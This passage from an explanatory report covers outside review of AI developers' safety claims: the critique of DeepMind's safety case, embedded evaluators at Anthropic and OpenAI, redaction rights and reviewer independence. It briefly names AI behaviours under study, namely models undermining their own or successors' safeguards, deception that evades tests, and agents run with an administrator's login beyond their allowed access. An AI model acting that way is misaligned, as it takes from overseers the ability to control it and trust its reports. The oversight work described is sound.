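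DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Barrett and colleagues challenged the first step with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change to a live system caused the damage because ordinary controls failed to stop it. An agent that can deploy code could cause the same kind of damage by mistake.

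They found the tests behind the second step to be moderately good evidence that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack the same abilities in real use. They thought behaviour tests alone can't provide enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision.

The safety case also lacked a proper description of the system and its setting. DeepMind didn't specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few researchers or by about 185,000 Google employees, some of whom run Search, Android and Gmail. DeepMind also didn't define severe harm, explain which changes would invalidate the case or justify accepting the remaining doubts.

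These gaps would be serious in a safety case for granting access. But Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used this one to decide on deployment or published it only as research. They had little contact with the company, so some of the missing documents may exist. They also praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, which made their review possible.

The review took about four months of one person's full-time work, while Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview in 24 hours before internal use. A developer that wants both speed and thorough outside review would have to involve reviewers during training, or have them examine the parts of the safety case that stay the same across models.

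### Reviewers inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, so they can check whether a safeguard works as the company describes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Banks and nuclear plants already host outside inspectors.

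METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems over three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. During the second, a six-day investigation at OpenAI after the July attack, METR and Redwood Research couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the infrastructure data.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions.

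OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They involve four organisations with narrower tasks:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors.
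- Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the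 evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The restriction on conversations matters because employees know about undocumented shortcuts. An evaluator examining access might learn from an engineer that a team has been starting agents with an administrator's login, and would then know where to look.

### Who controls what reviewers publish

Developers have given up some of their control over publication during 2026, but they still decide much of what readers see.

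| Review | What the company could do before publication | What reviewers could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6, March | Redact or veto the review | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Redact its own information or withdraw silently | That there were redactions, where METR thought them highly relevant |
| METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research, November | Redact non-public information | That there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
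| Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI | Request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions limited the conclusions |

Some work also continued under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could still veto their review in October, but it made no redactions.

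Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI delay or weaken an accurate account from a single employee.

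Redactions can make a review hard to check even when the company can't veto it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in its assessment of how much AI speeds up the company's research. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the unredacted report because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

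Charnock and colleagues propose a narrower right to redact. Evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers when a redaction affected the conclusions. They could access anything they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse, and they would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. At a minimum, they would examine how the developer monitors its agents, what the agents can access, and whether the developer's models are misaligned.

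They would also work continuously, because an agent's permissions can change in an afternoon. A senior employee would have to respond to their findings, and the developer would publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government if the company still didn't deal with them. OpenAI's staff saw warnings in May and June but didn't stop the tests, so a clear route to somebody with the power to stop them could help as much as a better monitor.

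### Secrecy, cost and independence

Embedded evaluators may accidentally learn trade secrets, for example by overhearing a conversation about a new training method. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving them company-managed devices, keeping them away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised. A developer's employees may be able to move straight to a rival, so evaluators under these restrictions could pose less risk than employees do.

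Developers may also worry about creating evidence that others could use against them. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing to host evaluators. Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that would let developers withdraw before publication. Such contracts might persuade more developers to take part, but they would also bring back the silent withdrawals that weakened METR's first report, unless evaluators could at least disclose that a company had left.

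Outside review needs skilled people as well as company time. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. Few organisations can do this work, and staff who spend months at one developer aren't available to examine another. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

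The hardest objection is that outside reviewers may not be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

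METR took no payment from Anthropic for the research assessment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR's published disagreements also show that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. But Anthropic invited the reviewers and can end the arrangement, so they are freer to criticise its evidence than to insist on seeing something it wants to hide.

Using several evaluators would make the result less dependent on one organisation's friendships or blind spots, but they would all still need the developer's permission for access. A legal right of access would remove that dependence on the developer. Illinois' SB 315 partly removes it by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, though the developer still chooses the auditor.
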